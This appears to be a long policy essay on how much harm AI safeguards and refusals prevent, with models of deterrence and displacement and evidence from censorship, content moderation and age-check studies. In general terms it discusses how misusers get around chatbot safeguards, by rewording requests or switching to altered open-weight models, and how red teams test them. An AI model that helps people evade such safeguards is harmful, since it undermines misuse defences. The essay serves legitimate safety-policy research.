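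Most of these critics would put the main defences where the harm happens. Narayanan and Kapoor favour email scanners, browsers that block malicious sites, and user training to protect against phishing. They suggest that social media companies counter disinformation by detecting and labelling automated accounts. Their 2026 essay adds screening of orders for synthetic DNA, rewards for people who report software flaws, and help for badly defended institutions such as schools and hospitals. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor whom Scientific American interviewed, wants banks to scan their own systems with the best AI available.

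Such defences do not depend on which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. They are also expensive and require many organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of organising this kind of work. The evidence for these defences is no better than the evidence for safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI-related harms.

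People who worry mainly that users will switch to chatbots with weaker safeguards tend to want common standards. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard, based on defences that some developers already use, to bring up the weakest products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research group GovAI, proposes that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish how often they block harmless requests. It also proposes making safeguards stricter as models become more useful for biological weapons, with separate access for vetted researchers. Such a standard would make switching between commercial chatbots less useful, but it would not affect altered models that people have already downloaded.

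Another option is to reserve strong barriers for the gravest risks. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5. The public version passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, while Anthropic released a version with fewer safeguards separately under the Mythos name (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Gomes would put controls further down the supply chain, in the chips that run AI models, since chips are one of the few places where a rule could still affect someone with a downloaded copy.

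### Which harms fit the argument

The four steps don't apply equally to every kind of misuse. The answers in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Do a few determined people cause most of it? | Will they pay a small cost? | Is there an unprotected substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on homework | No, each student hands in their own work | Some will, especially near a deadline | Yes, almost any chatbot |
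| Harassing messages | Partly, since some harassers persist | Often not, when acting on impulse | Yes, as insults need no advanced model |
| Impulsive image abuse | Probably not | Often not | Yes, for people who can find and use it |
| Organised fraud | Yes | Yes, if one method serves for thousands of messages | Yes |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes, but many lack the skill | Yes, but some months behind the best models |

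The critics' argument is weakest for impulsive image abuse, even though substitutes for commercial products exist. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) notes that readily available open-weight models already make deepfakes of people who haven't consented, and Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update calls altered open-weight models the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. A committed offender can therefore get round any commercial product's refusal, but a teenager with a sudden urge to humiliate a classmate may not know that these models exist, unless somebody offers one as a simple app.

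Many students cheat, so the claim about a few determined people doesn't apply to cheating. Refusals still protect little against it, because a chatbot can't recognise homework and every competing chatbot will write the essay. Any protection has to come from the school or from watermarks in the text.

Fraud fits the critics' argument best. A fraudster can use one workaround to target many victims, and often needs none because the emails look innocent. Email filters and other defences that protect the victim therefore have to provide most of the protection.

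The two sides may often be talking about different harms. Narayanan and Kapoor have made both arguments. In their 2025 essay they place the main defences outside the model but also say that training a model to refuse can "create friction against casual threat actors". In 2024 they described work with a large group of researchers on how much risk open-weight models add beyond existing tools. They considered the added risk low for finding software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The judgement about software predates models such as Mythos and is now out of date. The one about images implies that easy access matters even when other tools exist, which is what defenders of small barriers believe.

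The critics' argument may apply less well to mass-casualty weapons than to fraud, because determined attackers are not always competent. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are very bad at it: on Wikipedia's list of attacks by people other than governments, the median number of deaths is zero. Someone willing to spend a month getting round a safeguard may still fail, and an incompetent attacker is also the kind of person a capable model could help most. A refusal may therefore matter more here than the attacker's motivation suggests. It can't be the only defence, because one success could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the organism safely and spread it. Other defences can target these steps; for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders whether or not the buyer has used a chatbot.

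## How to work out what a barrier prevents

Defenders of small barriers tend to count the people who give up, while critics look at the harm the rest do. One calculation should include both, and it needs only a few quantities. It shows how a barrier could stop three quarters of the people who want to misuse a product and still prevent very little harm.

### How many people a small cost stops

The usual starting point is the economic approach in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different benefits and costs.

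Applied to safeguards, this gives a threshold model. A person's net benefit from a misuse is what it is worth to them minus the trouble it already takes, and they go ahead if that is above zero. A barrier adds trouble, so it stops everyone whose net benefit was positive but smaller than the added trouble. If most people who would have gone ahead were barely interested, it stops most of them.

As an invented example, suppose people who want to misuse a tool are willing to spend an average of two minutes getting past a barrier. If their patience follows an exponential distribution, in which many people give up almost at once and a few carry on much longer, the share that a barrier stops is 1 − e^(−c/m), where c is the time the barrier takes and m is the average time people are willing to spend. A two-minute barrier stops 63% of them. If they are willing to spend an hour on average, the same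 barrier stops only 3%. Doubling the barrier to four minutes raises the 63% to 86%, so the first two minutes stop far more people than the next two.

A small barrier can stop far more people than the time it takes would suggest. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) studied a health insurance programme for people on low incomes in Massachusetts. Until 2010 the programme automatically enrolled its poorest approved applicants if they didn't choose one of the free plans. When it stopped, they had to pick a plan by phone, by post or online, and new enrolment fell by 33%. The insurance was worth roughly $550 to $1,300 to the average person who hadn't chosen, far more than the trouble of a phone call. Shepard and Wagner mostly attribute the drop to inattention and forgetting.

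*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a threshold model for AI that covers large-scale harm by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer pays a group, called a red team, to attack its safeguards and try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long this takes and adds time for the account bans that real users would face. Experts then estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attempt, and how their chance of success grows with time spent.

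In this model, a safeguard can reduce harm even if nobody gives up. Suppose a novice is willing to spend 60 days and loses 20 of them to getting round safeguards. The novice then has the same chance of success as someone who spends 40 days with an unprotected AI model. The developer averages these chances over all novices, multiplies the average by the number of attempts and the damage from each success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests, because there is then little time for the safeguards to use up.

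### From people stopped to harm prevented

For everyday misuse a simpler formula will do. Divide the people who would misuse a product into groups, work out the following product for each group, and add up the results:

**share of harm prevented = (group's share of all harm) × (share of the group kept out) × (1 − share who move elsewhere × relative harm of the substitute)**

People are kept out if they meet the barrier and don't get around it. The share who move elsewhere is the fraction of those people who switch to a substitute. The last term is the harm they do with the substitute divided by the harm they would have done with the original product, so 1 means equally harmful and 0.5 means half as harmful.

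In an invented group of 1,000 would-be misusers, 950 are casual and would each do one unit of harm, and 50 are determined. A barrier keeps out 80% of the casual users and none of the determined ones, so it stops 760 people. If each determined user also does one unit of harm, the total without the barrier is 1,000 units and the barrier prevents 76% of it. If each does 19 units, the two groups would do equal harm without the barrier, and it prevents 40% of the total. If each does 100 units, the total without the barrier is 5,950 and the barrier prevents about 13%.

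The table adds displacement to the same example.

| Harm by each determined actor | Nobody moves elsewhere | Half move to an equally harmful product | Half move to one twice as harmful | Half move to one three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 76% less harm | 38% less | No change | 38% more |
| 19 units | 40% less | 20% less | No change | 20% more |
| 100 units | 13% less | 6% less | No change | 6% more |

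The barrier stops the same 760 people in all twelve cells, so a company could truthfully announce in each case that it had turned away 76% of misusers, even in the three where the barrier made things worse.

A barrier prevents no net harm once the share of people who move to a substitute, multiplied by the substitute's harm relative to the original, reaches 1. If a quarter of people move, the substitute has to be four times as harmful as the original to cancel the benefit. If everyone moves to a substitute that is half as harmful, the barrier prevents as much harm as if half of them had given up.

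In the United States, a barrier to misusing the opioid painkiller OxyContin led some people to switch to heroin, a harmful substitute. A version of OxyContin that was harder to abuse replaced the original in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, concluded that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. In later work, Powell and Pacula found that the move to illegal markets eventually raised the overall overdose rate, meaning that it caused more overdoses than the new version prevented.

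People who depend on a drug have an unusually strong reason to replace it, so users probably won't seek a substitute every time a chatbot refuses. But someone who does turn to an altered open-weight model may go on to use it for things the original product would never have allowed.

### What a barrier selects for

The example assumed that the barrier stopped only casual users, but real barriers stop people who lack the knowledge or resources to get past them, whatever their intent. A refusal that can be bypassed with clever wording stops people who don't know the wording, and the need for a powerful computer stops people who can't afford one. A barrier may therefore stop a spiteful person with no technical skill but not a bored programmer.

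Economists have studied this kind of sorting in welfare programmes. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) used the word "ordeals" for burdens that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that have no value in themselves. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another. An ordeal equivalent to losing 11 units will deter the second applicant, while the first will still apply and come out 89 ahead, so no official has to judge which of them needs the money.

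An ordeal lets through the people who most value what it restricts. In welfare those are meant to be the neediest people, but among misusers they are the most determined. If an answer from a chatbot is worth 100 to a nurse, 10 to a prankster and 1,000 to a fraudster, a hassle with a burden of 11 on the same scale deters only the prankster. Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people a programme is for. An identity check may meet that condition, because a fraudster has more to fear from giving a name than a nurse does, but having to reword a request probably doesn't.

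Field studies of ordeals have reached opposite results. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year. In half the villages, officials visited households and enrolled those that passed a test of their possessions. In the other half, people had to apply by travelling a few kilometres and queuing to take the same test. The families who received money in the villages where people had to apply were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest were also twice as likely to get the money there, although about 40% of them didn't apply.

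Making the journey longer put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions, so it reduced applications without improving the selection. Alatas and colleagues estimate that richer families stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, which made even a small effort not worthwhile. For AI, this suggests that a short application works best when dishonest applicants expect a later check to catch them, and that a longer form may not help.

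*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found the reverse in the United States, where closing a local Social Security office made it harder to apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%. The people who gave up were therefore more likely to have qualified than those who persisted. People with little education and moderately severe conditions were especially affected. American applicants also faced a test, so a check at the end doesn't guarantee good selection.

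In their appendix, Deshpande and Li use a simple model to show that a hassle can weigh more on either of two groups. One that takes time falls more heavily on people with higher wages, while one that takes mental effort, such as complicated paperwork, falls more heavily on people who find such work difficult. According to Kleinman (2026), other researchers haven't settled which effect is usually larger.

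A safeguard will mostly stop the least harmful misusers if they are also the ones who give up most easily. A similar pattern appeared in Massachusetts, where the people put off by the extra step valued the insurance 28% less than other enrollees, but their medical spending was 44% lower, so leaving them out saved relatively little.

Some of the people a barrier stops would have done no harm anyway. J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* describes a trial that gave some parents free chlorine for their drinking water and others vouchers to exchange for it. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted the chlorine but not used it, and just as many households treated their water. That is excellent targeting for a health programme. But a would-be poisoner who can't be bothered to reword a request may also be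 someone who would never have used the answer, in which case stopping them prevents no harm.

A barrier that takes skill to get past has an advantage over one that only takes motivation, because it also stops determined users who lack the skill. Suppose the barrier in the example still stopped 760 people, but stopped casual and determined users at the same rate of 76%. If nobody moved elsewhere, it would prevent 76% of the harm, however much damage each determined user did. This advantage shrinks if unskilled fraudsters can learn a workaround or pay someone for it, and the barrier also blocks honest people who lack the skill.

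Charging a fee is also a poor way to select who should get through. J-PAL's *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products* reports that when a Kenyan programme began charging an average of 30 cents per child for deworming tablets, take-up fell from 75% to 18%. Parents whose children had more worms were no more willing to pay. A subscription fee may likewise deter a poor student with a good reason to use a model, but not a fraudster who expects to earn it back.

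### Subtracting the cost to honest users

The formula leaves out the barrier's burden on everyone else. Becker's analysis counts the cost of fighting crime as well as the damage from crime. The amount of crime that minimises society's total loss is therefore not necessarily zero, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. The corresponding calculation for a safeguard is the harm it prevents, minus the losses of honest users who give up, the trouble it causes honest users who get through, and the cost of running it.

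To continue the invented example, suppose 100,000 honest people use the same product and the filter wrongly stops 5% of them. Of those 5,000, 1,000 give up and lose something worth half a unit each. The other 4,000 get through after a delay and lose a tenth of a unit each. Honest users lose 900 units altogether, and the barrier prevents at most 760, so it isn't worth having even though it stops 76% of misusers. If the filter wrongly stopped only 1% of honest users, and they behaved in the same way, they would lose 180 units, and the barrier would be worth having even if half of the misusers it kept out moved to an equally harmful product.

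This sum should use the amount of harm prevented, not the share. The barrier prevents 760 units of harm whether each determined actor does one unit or 100. That is 76% of the total in the first case and 13% in the second, but the barrier is worth the same to society in both. If a safeguard leaves most of the harm in place, other defences are needed, but it doesn't follow that the safeguard should be removed.

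Deshpande and Li did a full calculation of this kind for the office closings. They counted the benefits that deserving people lost and the extra time that people who still applied spent dealing with busier offices. They compared these losses with savings such as rent, processing costs and the time of people who no longer applied. The losses came to 5.4 times the savings. That figure depends on the government's standard of who deserves help. When they counted only people with the most severe conditions as deserving, the closings did more good than harm. Estimates for AI safeguards will be just as sensitive to which users count as honest and how much their lost work is worth.

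### What the two sides would have to measure

Defenders and critics could use the same formula and still disagree about four of its inputs. One is how many people give up, which a company can't learn from its own records alone.

Another question is where the rest of the users go. Answering it requires data from several products at once and a way to compare the harm people do with each.

The hardest factor to measure is probably who does the harm, because a company's records cover requests and not injuries. Changing this factor alone lowered the result in the example from 76% to 13%.

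The last question is whether the barrier will keep working. The formula describes a single moment, and its values can change, especially if people need to learn a workaround only once. If the workaround spread and the share of casual users kept out fell from 80% to 20%, the barrier in the example would stop 190 people instead of 760. Honest users who never looked for the workaround would still be inconvenienced as much as before.

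## How many people give up: internet censorship and content moderation

Governments and social media companies put small obstacles in people's way long before AI companies did, so researchers have had time to count how many people give up. The largest case is China's Great Firewall, which was Scott Alexander's original example of a trivial inconvenience.

### A tax on information

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) divides Chinese censorship into fear, flooding and friction. Fear means punishing people for what they publish, and the government mostly reserves it for journalists, activists and others with large followings. Flooding means drowning out a subject with other material. As part of this, government workers write some 448 million distracting posts a year under false names. Ordinary people mostly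 face friction. For example, the firewall blocks a foreign website, and anyone who still wants it has to find, install and perhaps pay for a VPN.

Roberts compares this friction to a tax. People can get the information if they spend time and money, so those who get it either want it badly or can easily spare both. Everyone else uses a Chinese website that needs no VPN.

Very few people get round the firewall. Roberts's book *Censored* analyses a 2015 survey of urban residents, of whom 60% had ever used the internet. Of those internet users, 52%, or about 31% of everyone surveyed, knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Only 5% of all respondents had ever crossed it. Among people who knew it could be done, about one in six had done it. That is three times the overall rate, which also counts people who didn't know they could cross the firewall and so weren't deterred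 by the price of a VPN.

When the survey asked people who knew about the firewall why they hadn't crossed it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too bothersome. Very few mentioned fear, though people who are afraid of the government may not say so in a survey. Only not knowing how and finding it too bothersome count as friction, because people with no reason to cross the firewall wouldn't have done so even if it were easy.

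Roberts found that the people who do get past the firewall are younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than other people, and more likely to have travelled abroad. The firewall therefore lets through the citizens who might cause the government most trouble, but it separates them from the much larger public they would need to persuade and makes them easier to watch.

Friction also helps a censor because people often don't notice it. A page that loads slowly or not at all looks like a technical fault. *Censored* describes an experiment in which some readers saw a block page when they tried to open an article. They were more likely than other readers to keep looking for information on its subject, and less likely afterwards to support internet regulation. In a comparison of similar social media posts, people whose posts censors had removed were more likely to keep writing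 about the same topic than people whose posts had stayed up.

A barrier can be effective without being technically impressive. For *The Locknet*, Batke and Edelson (2025) reviewed the research on Chinese censorship and interviewed experts for more than a year. They report that between 3% and 25% of sensitive traffic gets through the firewall even when nobody is trying to evade it. They still consider the system highly effective, because a missing app or a glitchy connection is often enough to make people lose interest, and most users want television, sports scores and cat videos in their own language anyway.

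Batke and Edelson also describe a ban that had the opposite effect. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, more than half a million Americans joined the Chinese app RedNote within two days, many of them in protest, even though the app was unfamiliar and mostly in Chinese. A barrier that people see and resent can give them a motive they didn't have before.

### Beijing students with a free way through

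A survey can't show how many of those 26 people would have read foreign news if access had been easy. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by making access easy. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in 2015 and set aside 331 who already used a tool for getting round the firewall. Two thirds of the rest, chosen at random, received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools, worth $25 a month. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then worked automatically.

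Only 55% of the students who got the tool and no further encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. Of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time, 86% activated that account within a week, so ignored messages alone don't explain the low uptake. About a quarter of those who activated the tool hardly used it later, and fewer than 5% of the remaining active users regularly read foreign news. So of every hundred students who received free access, about 40 used it actively and no more than two regularly read the news that the firewall is meant to block.

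Another randomly chosen group got both the tool and four months of encouragement. For the first two months they received newsletters describing foreign news sites, which had no visible effect on their reading. For the next two months they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among those who had activated the tool, time on the site rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. Averaged over everyone in the group, including students who never activated the tool, they spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students with access alone. This is a small increase, but even paying subscribers in America spent only about 13 minutes a week there. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

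Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Fear was probably not the main obstacle, because a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. They can't rule out other explanations, such as habit. But being able to reach the sites changed almost nothing on its own, and neither did knowing that they existed, while a temporary reason to visit them had an effect that lasted at least a year.

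The experiment probably understates the effect of friction. At the more prestigious university, 22% of the participants already had a tool, so the experiment excluded the students who most wanted foreign websites. The rest had already declined to pay a small price. The participants were also elite students, and nearly a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though the dropouts did not differ much from the others.

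The experiment matters for the formula in the previous section because it shows that the number of people who don't get past a barrier can be a very poor guide to what the barrier prevents. About 98 in every hundred of these students did not regularly read foreign news, with or without the firewall in their way. But the firewall may have helped keep them uninterested, since people who never see something can't find out that they like it.

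### The same barrier in Ukraine and Russia

In May 2017 Ukraine blocked VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook and one of the most popular sites in the country. Users clearly wanted access to the site, and they could legally reach it with a VPN. In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko compared users living just north of the Crimean border with users in Crimea, where the block didn't apply. Before the ban, activity on both sides had followed a similar trend.

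Golovchenko reports in The Journal of Politics that at least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging in a month or more after the ban, so hardly anyone stopped using the network entirely. But they posted far less, and the decline was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones. Golovchenko attributes the decline to the few seconds that a VPN adds to logging in. Some of it must have another cause, because people have less reason to visit a social network when their friends post less.

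Golovchenko suggests that a ban like Ukraine's on VKontakte can work if it slows people down, if a similar service is still permitted, and if the banned service was already well known. People gave up on VKontakte partly because Facebook was available. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cites an estimate that VKontakte lost 3.7 million Ukrainian users in the two weeks after the ban was announced, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. If all of Facebook's new users came from VKontakte, they would account for 59% of VKontakte's losses. A move to Facebook suited the Ukrainian government, which objected to Russian control of VKontakte and not to social networks. The need for an alternative is awkward for AI companies, because they want to prevent misuse and not just move it to another service.

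Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) describes an analysis of more than 300,000 Ukrainian VKontakte profiles. After the ban, the number of active users fell to about a third, and those who remained were more closely connected with one another, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine.

This needn't mean the ban radicalised anyone. Suppose a network has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are militants. If 667 of the others leave and all the militants stay, the militants' share rises from 10% to 30% even though nobody has changed their mind. The militants may become more extreme later, now that they mostly hear from each other, but showing this would require following the same people before and after the ban. In either case, the ban reduced the number of people the militants could reach on the site.

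Russia's own blocks stopped fewer people. According to the think-tank CEPA, VPN use is widespread there because the government made a mistake in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It quickly blocked independent news sites and popular platforms such as Instagram but left others open for a while, which gave people time to learn about VPNs. Nearly everyone in China leaves the same technical barrier alone, but it was too low to stop many Russians, who had recently lost something they used every day. The government has since tried to deter VPN use, and the obstacles are no longer trivial. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in April that the government had asked banks and online shops to turn away customers who use a VPN, that courts treat VPN use as an aggravating factor in criminal cases, and that one expert expected prohibitive prices to make people give VPNs up.

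### A question before posting

Social media companies can run experiments on friction that governments can't, and some of their barriers are very small. In 2021 Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to send a reply its software had flagged as offensive. The prompt showed the reply again with buttons to send, edit or delete it, so ignoring the prompt took one click.

In a six-week experiment, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly assigned 219,052 Twitter users to see or not see prompts asking them to reconsider potentially offensive replies. People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Twitter says that only 37% of the revised replies became less offensive, so about 17% of all prompted replies were either cancelled or made less offensive. A post on an LSE blog reports similar results from an earlier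 Twitter test, in which 34% of people revised or deleted their reply.

Overall, users in the prompt group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. This is smaller than 17% partly because nobody saw more than two prompts a day, and heavy users sent many offensive replies that didn't trigger a prompt. The total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompts didn't make people less willing to talk.

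One result complicates the division into casual users and determined actors. People who eventually triggered five or more prompts responded to their first one much like people who triggered only one. It seems that even habitual offenders write some of their insults in a temper and will reconsider if interrupted. But with each further prompt, people became more likely to send the reply unchanged, and frequent offenders had more opportunities to get used to the prompts.

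The trial has two weaknesses. Twitter's software decided which replies counted as offensive, so a user who reworded an insult and escaped detection would appear to have improved. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the software on about 95% of the replies it had flagged. The researchers also could not see whether anyone later sent the insult from another account or on another platform.

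Twitter has also asked people whether they want to read an article before sharing it, and WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. Unlike a prompt about a single insult, these measures apply again each time somebody passes the message on, so their effect compounds. If they put off one person in ten at every step, a message that has to pass through six people in a row will get through only 53% as often as before. A chatbot's refusals compound in this way only if the harm depends on many people each asking the chatbot for something.

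### Warnings about the law

The criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested a more serious warning on men looking for pornography. They couldn't use illegal material for legal and ethical reasons, so they built fake websites that resembled it. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates these warnings as effective.

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022) tested warnings on a website that claimed to offer legal pornography with performers who looked very young. Of the 100 visitors who saw no warning, 27% turned back at the entrance. Of the 319 who saw one of four warnings, between 38% and 52% turned back, depending on the message. The warnings therefore stopped between 15% and 34% of the people who would otherwise have tried to enter.

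All four warnings took equally long to click past, so friction can't explain the differences between them. The two most effective warnings said that police could trace the visitor's internet address or that the material might be illegal, and each turned back about half of the visitors who saw it. Warnings about harm to viewers or to the people in the pictures turned back fewer. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that much of the effect came from fear of being caught. In China, Roberts found that censorship worked mostly through friction and very little through fear.

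In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) studied something closer to a common form of image abuse. Their fake site offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the men who went straight to the landing page without seeing a warning, 60% tried to enter. This fell to 43% among men who first saw a message saying that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and to 38% when the message included an animation. The plain message therefore stopped roughly three in ten of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter, and the animated one stopped nearly four in ten.

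These are large effects for a few lines of text. But the men had only just come across the site and had nothing invested in it. The researchers also didn't find out where the men went next, so those who turned back could have gone straight to another pornography site.

### Quarantined communities

Reddit consists of thousands of volunteer-run forums called subreddits. When Reddit quarantines a subreddit, visitors have to click past a warning to enter, and it no longer appears in feeds or search results. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used more than 85 million posts to study the quarantines of two large subreddits: r/TheRedPill, known for misogyny, and r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that other users often accused of racism.

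The number of new users fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald. Existing members' language didn't become less misogynistic or racist, and overall activity fell in only one of the two forums. A forum can lose more than half of its newcomers and stay as busy as before, at least for a time, because its regulars write most of its content. However, *Reddit quarantined*, a separate study of r/TheRedPill and another men's forum, r/Braincels, found significant drops in activity in both.

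The 79.5% figure combines people who turned back at the warning page with people who never heard of the forum because Reddit had stopped showing it to them. Many newcomers were probably in the second group, so the figure should not be read as the share who gave up. A chatbot's refusal, by contrast, affects only people who have already had the idea of misusing it.

### After a ban

*Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) covers the later history of r/The_Donald. Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, restricted it in February 2020 and banned it in June 2020. By then some members had built a copy of it on their own website, where Reddit's rules didn't apply.

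On the same day, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content but didn't suspend their users, so researchers could see what those users did next. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) tracked around 189,000 of them through nearly all the public comments on Reddit in 2020. The study compared these users with others before and after the ban. It left out comments in the banned forums, since those would have disappeared whatever people did.

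The former members didn't leave Reddit any faster than other users. The most committed of them wrote about 5% more comments elsewhere on the site, a lasting increase that came entirely from users of left-wing forums. They returned to forums they already knew and tried new ones for a few weeks. But the former members used about 20% fewer slurs in those places than before, mainly because right-wing users wrote fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments. The drop appeared even when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared people within the same discussion, so moving to politer forums doesn't fully explain it.

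They also did not regroup. They replied to one another more often for about a week after the ban, probably to complain about it, and then stopped. This is the best evidence so far that people who move after a ban may behave better in the new place than the old one. Offenders in a hateful forum encourage one another, and scattering them removes that encouragement.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko's count of slurs misses hatred expressed in other words, and people who have just seen Reddit ban 2,000 forums have a reason to choose their words carefully. The 5% increase doesn't show whether users replaced all the comments they used to write in the banned forums. Most importantly, the researchers could see only Reddit, so someone who wrote politely there but posted slurs on r/The_Donald's new website would look like a success. They cite Rizzi's research on Twitter, where a stricter policy in 2020 reduced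 racist hate speech but may have pushed some of it onto other platforms.

The table sets the main results side by side. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

| Barrier | Outcome | Size | Did anyone measure displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Firewall | Urban residents who had ever crossed it | 5% | No |
| Firewall removed for Beijing students | Active users who regularly read foreign news | Under 5% | Not applicable |
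| Ukraine's block on VKontakte | Active users | Down by about two thirds | Roughly, from Facebook's growth |
| Twitter's prompt | Offensive replies sent | 6.4% fewer | No |
| Legal warning on a fake image-sharing site | Visitors who tried to enter | 43% or 38%, against 60% without it | No |
| Reddit quarantine | New users | 58% and 79.5% fewer | No |
| Reddit ban | Slurs by former members elsewhere on Reddit | About 20% fewer | Only within Reddit |

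### Which results apply to chatbots

Prompts and warnings are the closest to a chatbot's refusal, because they interrupt one person at a screen who is about to do something. In the trials, they stopped between about a tenth and two fifths of the people who would otherwise have gone ahead. A refusal should stop somewhat more, because the user can't click past it and has to think of another way to ask. Refusals may also become less effective, as Twitter's prompt did, as people learn that the first one is seldom final.

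The warning trials also suggest that AI companies could try telling users, when refusing a request, that they keep a record of such requests and may ban the account. This should deter more people than explaining why the request is harmful, but honest users would find it unpleasant.

The larger effects depend more on how social networks work. VKontakte became less useful to each person as others left, and Reddit's quarantine worked partly by hiding a forum from people who weren't looking for it. A chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it. Social effects do matter, however, where people gather to share harmful images or tips for making them. Hiding or breaking up such a group could reduce misuse even if the tools didn't change, because newcomers would have to find the methods themselves.

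Roberts's work also suggests a drawback to telling users about a block, as Anthropic now does with Fable 5. People who notice a block are more likely to resist it, so a censor does best with barriers that look like technical faults. An AI company that shows its blocks for the sake of honest users has to accept that some other users will try harder to get around them.

The level of demand is the hardest part of the Chinese evidence to apply to AI misuse. Hardly any of the Beijing students wanted foreign news enough to read it when it was free, which is a large part of why the firewall looks so effective. But among the students whose browsing Chen and Yang could observe, 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool at least once to look at pornography, much of which the firewall also blocks. The desire to undress a classmate with an image tool is probably closer to the demand for pornography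 than to the demand for foreign news, so the Chinese figures for news are likely to overstate how many people would give up.

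## Where blocked users go: age checks on websites

Most studies of censorship and moderation measure how many people leave a website but not what they do next. Age checks on pornography sites are the best-measured exception, because researchers have tracked the same devices across sites before and after access changed.

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to verify that visitors are at least 18, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. A site has to ask for something like an identity document or payment card details, not just a ticked box, or risk a fine. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, chose to block everyone, including adults, in nearly every state with such a law. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Someone blocked by Pornhub could use a VPN to appear to be in another state, switch to a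 rival, or give up.

### A hundred hours of browsing

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured how much browsing shifted under age-check laws, and where it went. They used records from Comscore, a company that rewards people for installing software that logs the sites they visit. The panel covered about 550,000 computers, phones and tablets between 2022 and 2024, all belonging to adults. The software logs visits even when a VPN is on, and Comscore knows where each panellist lives, so a Texan who seems to be browsing from California still counts as a Texan. The study compared devices in 15 states that had age-check laws with devices in states where Pornhub was still available.

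The table gives the rounded results for the second month after a block, on the 25 adult sites where people spent the most time.

| What happened to the time | Of 100 hours before the block | Of the 50 restricted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 | Not applicable |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 | 20% |
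| Ended | 10 | 20% |

Half of the time was spent on sites that never restricted anyone, so the last column better shows how people respond to a barrier. Of every five hours affected by a barrier, people kept about three by getting around it, moved one elsewhere and gave up one. Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, so its figures alone would have given a very different impression.

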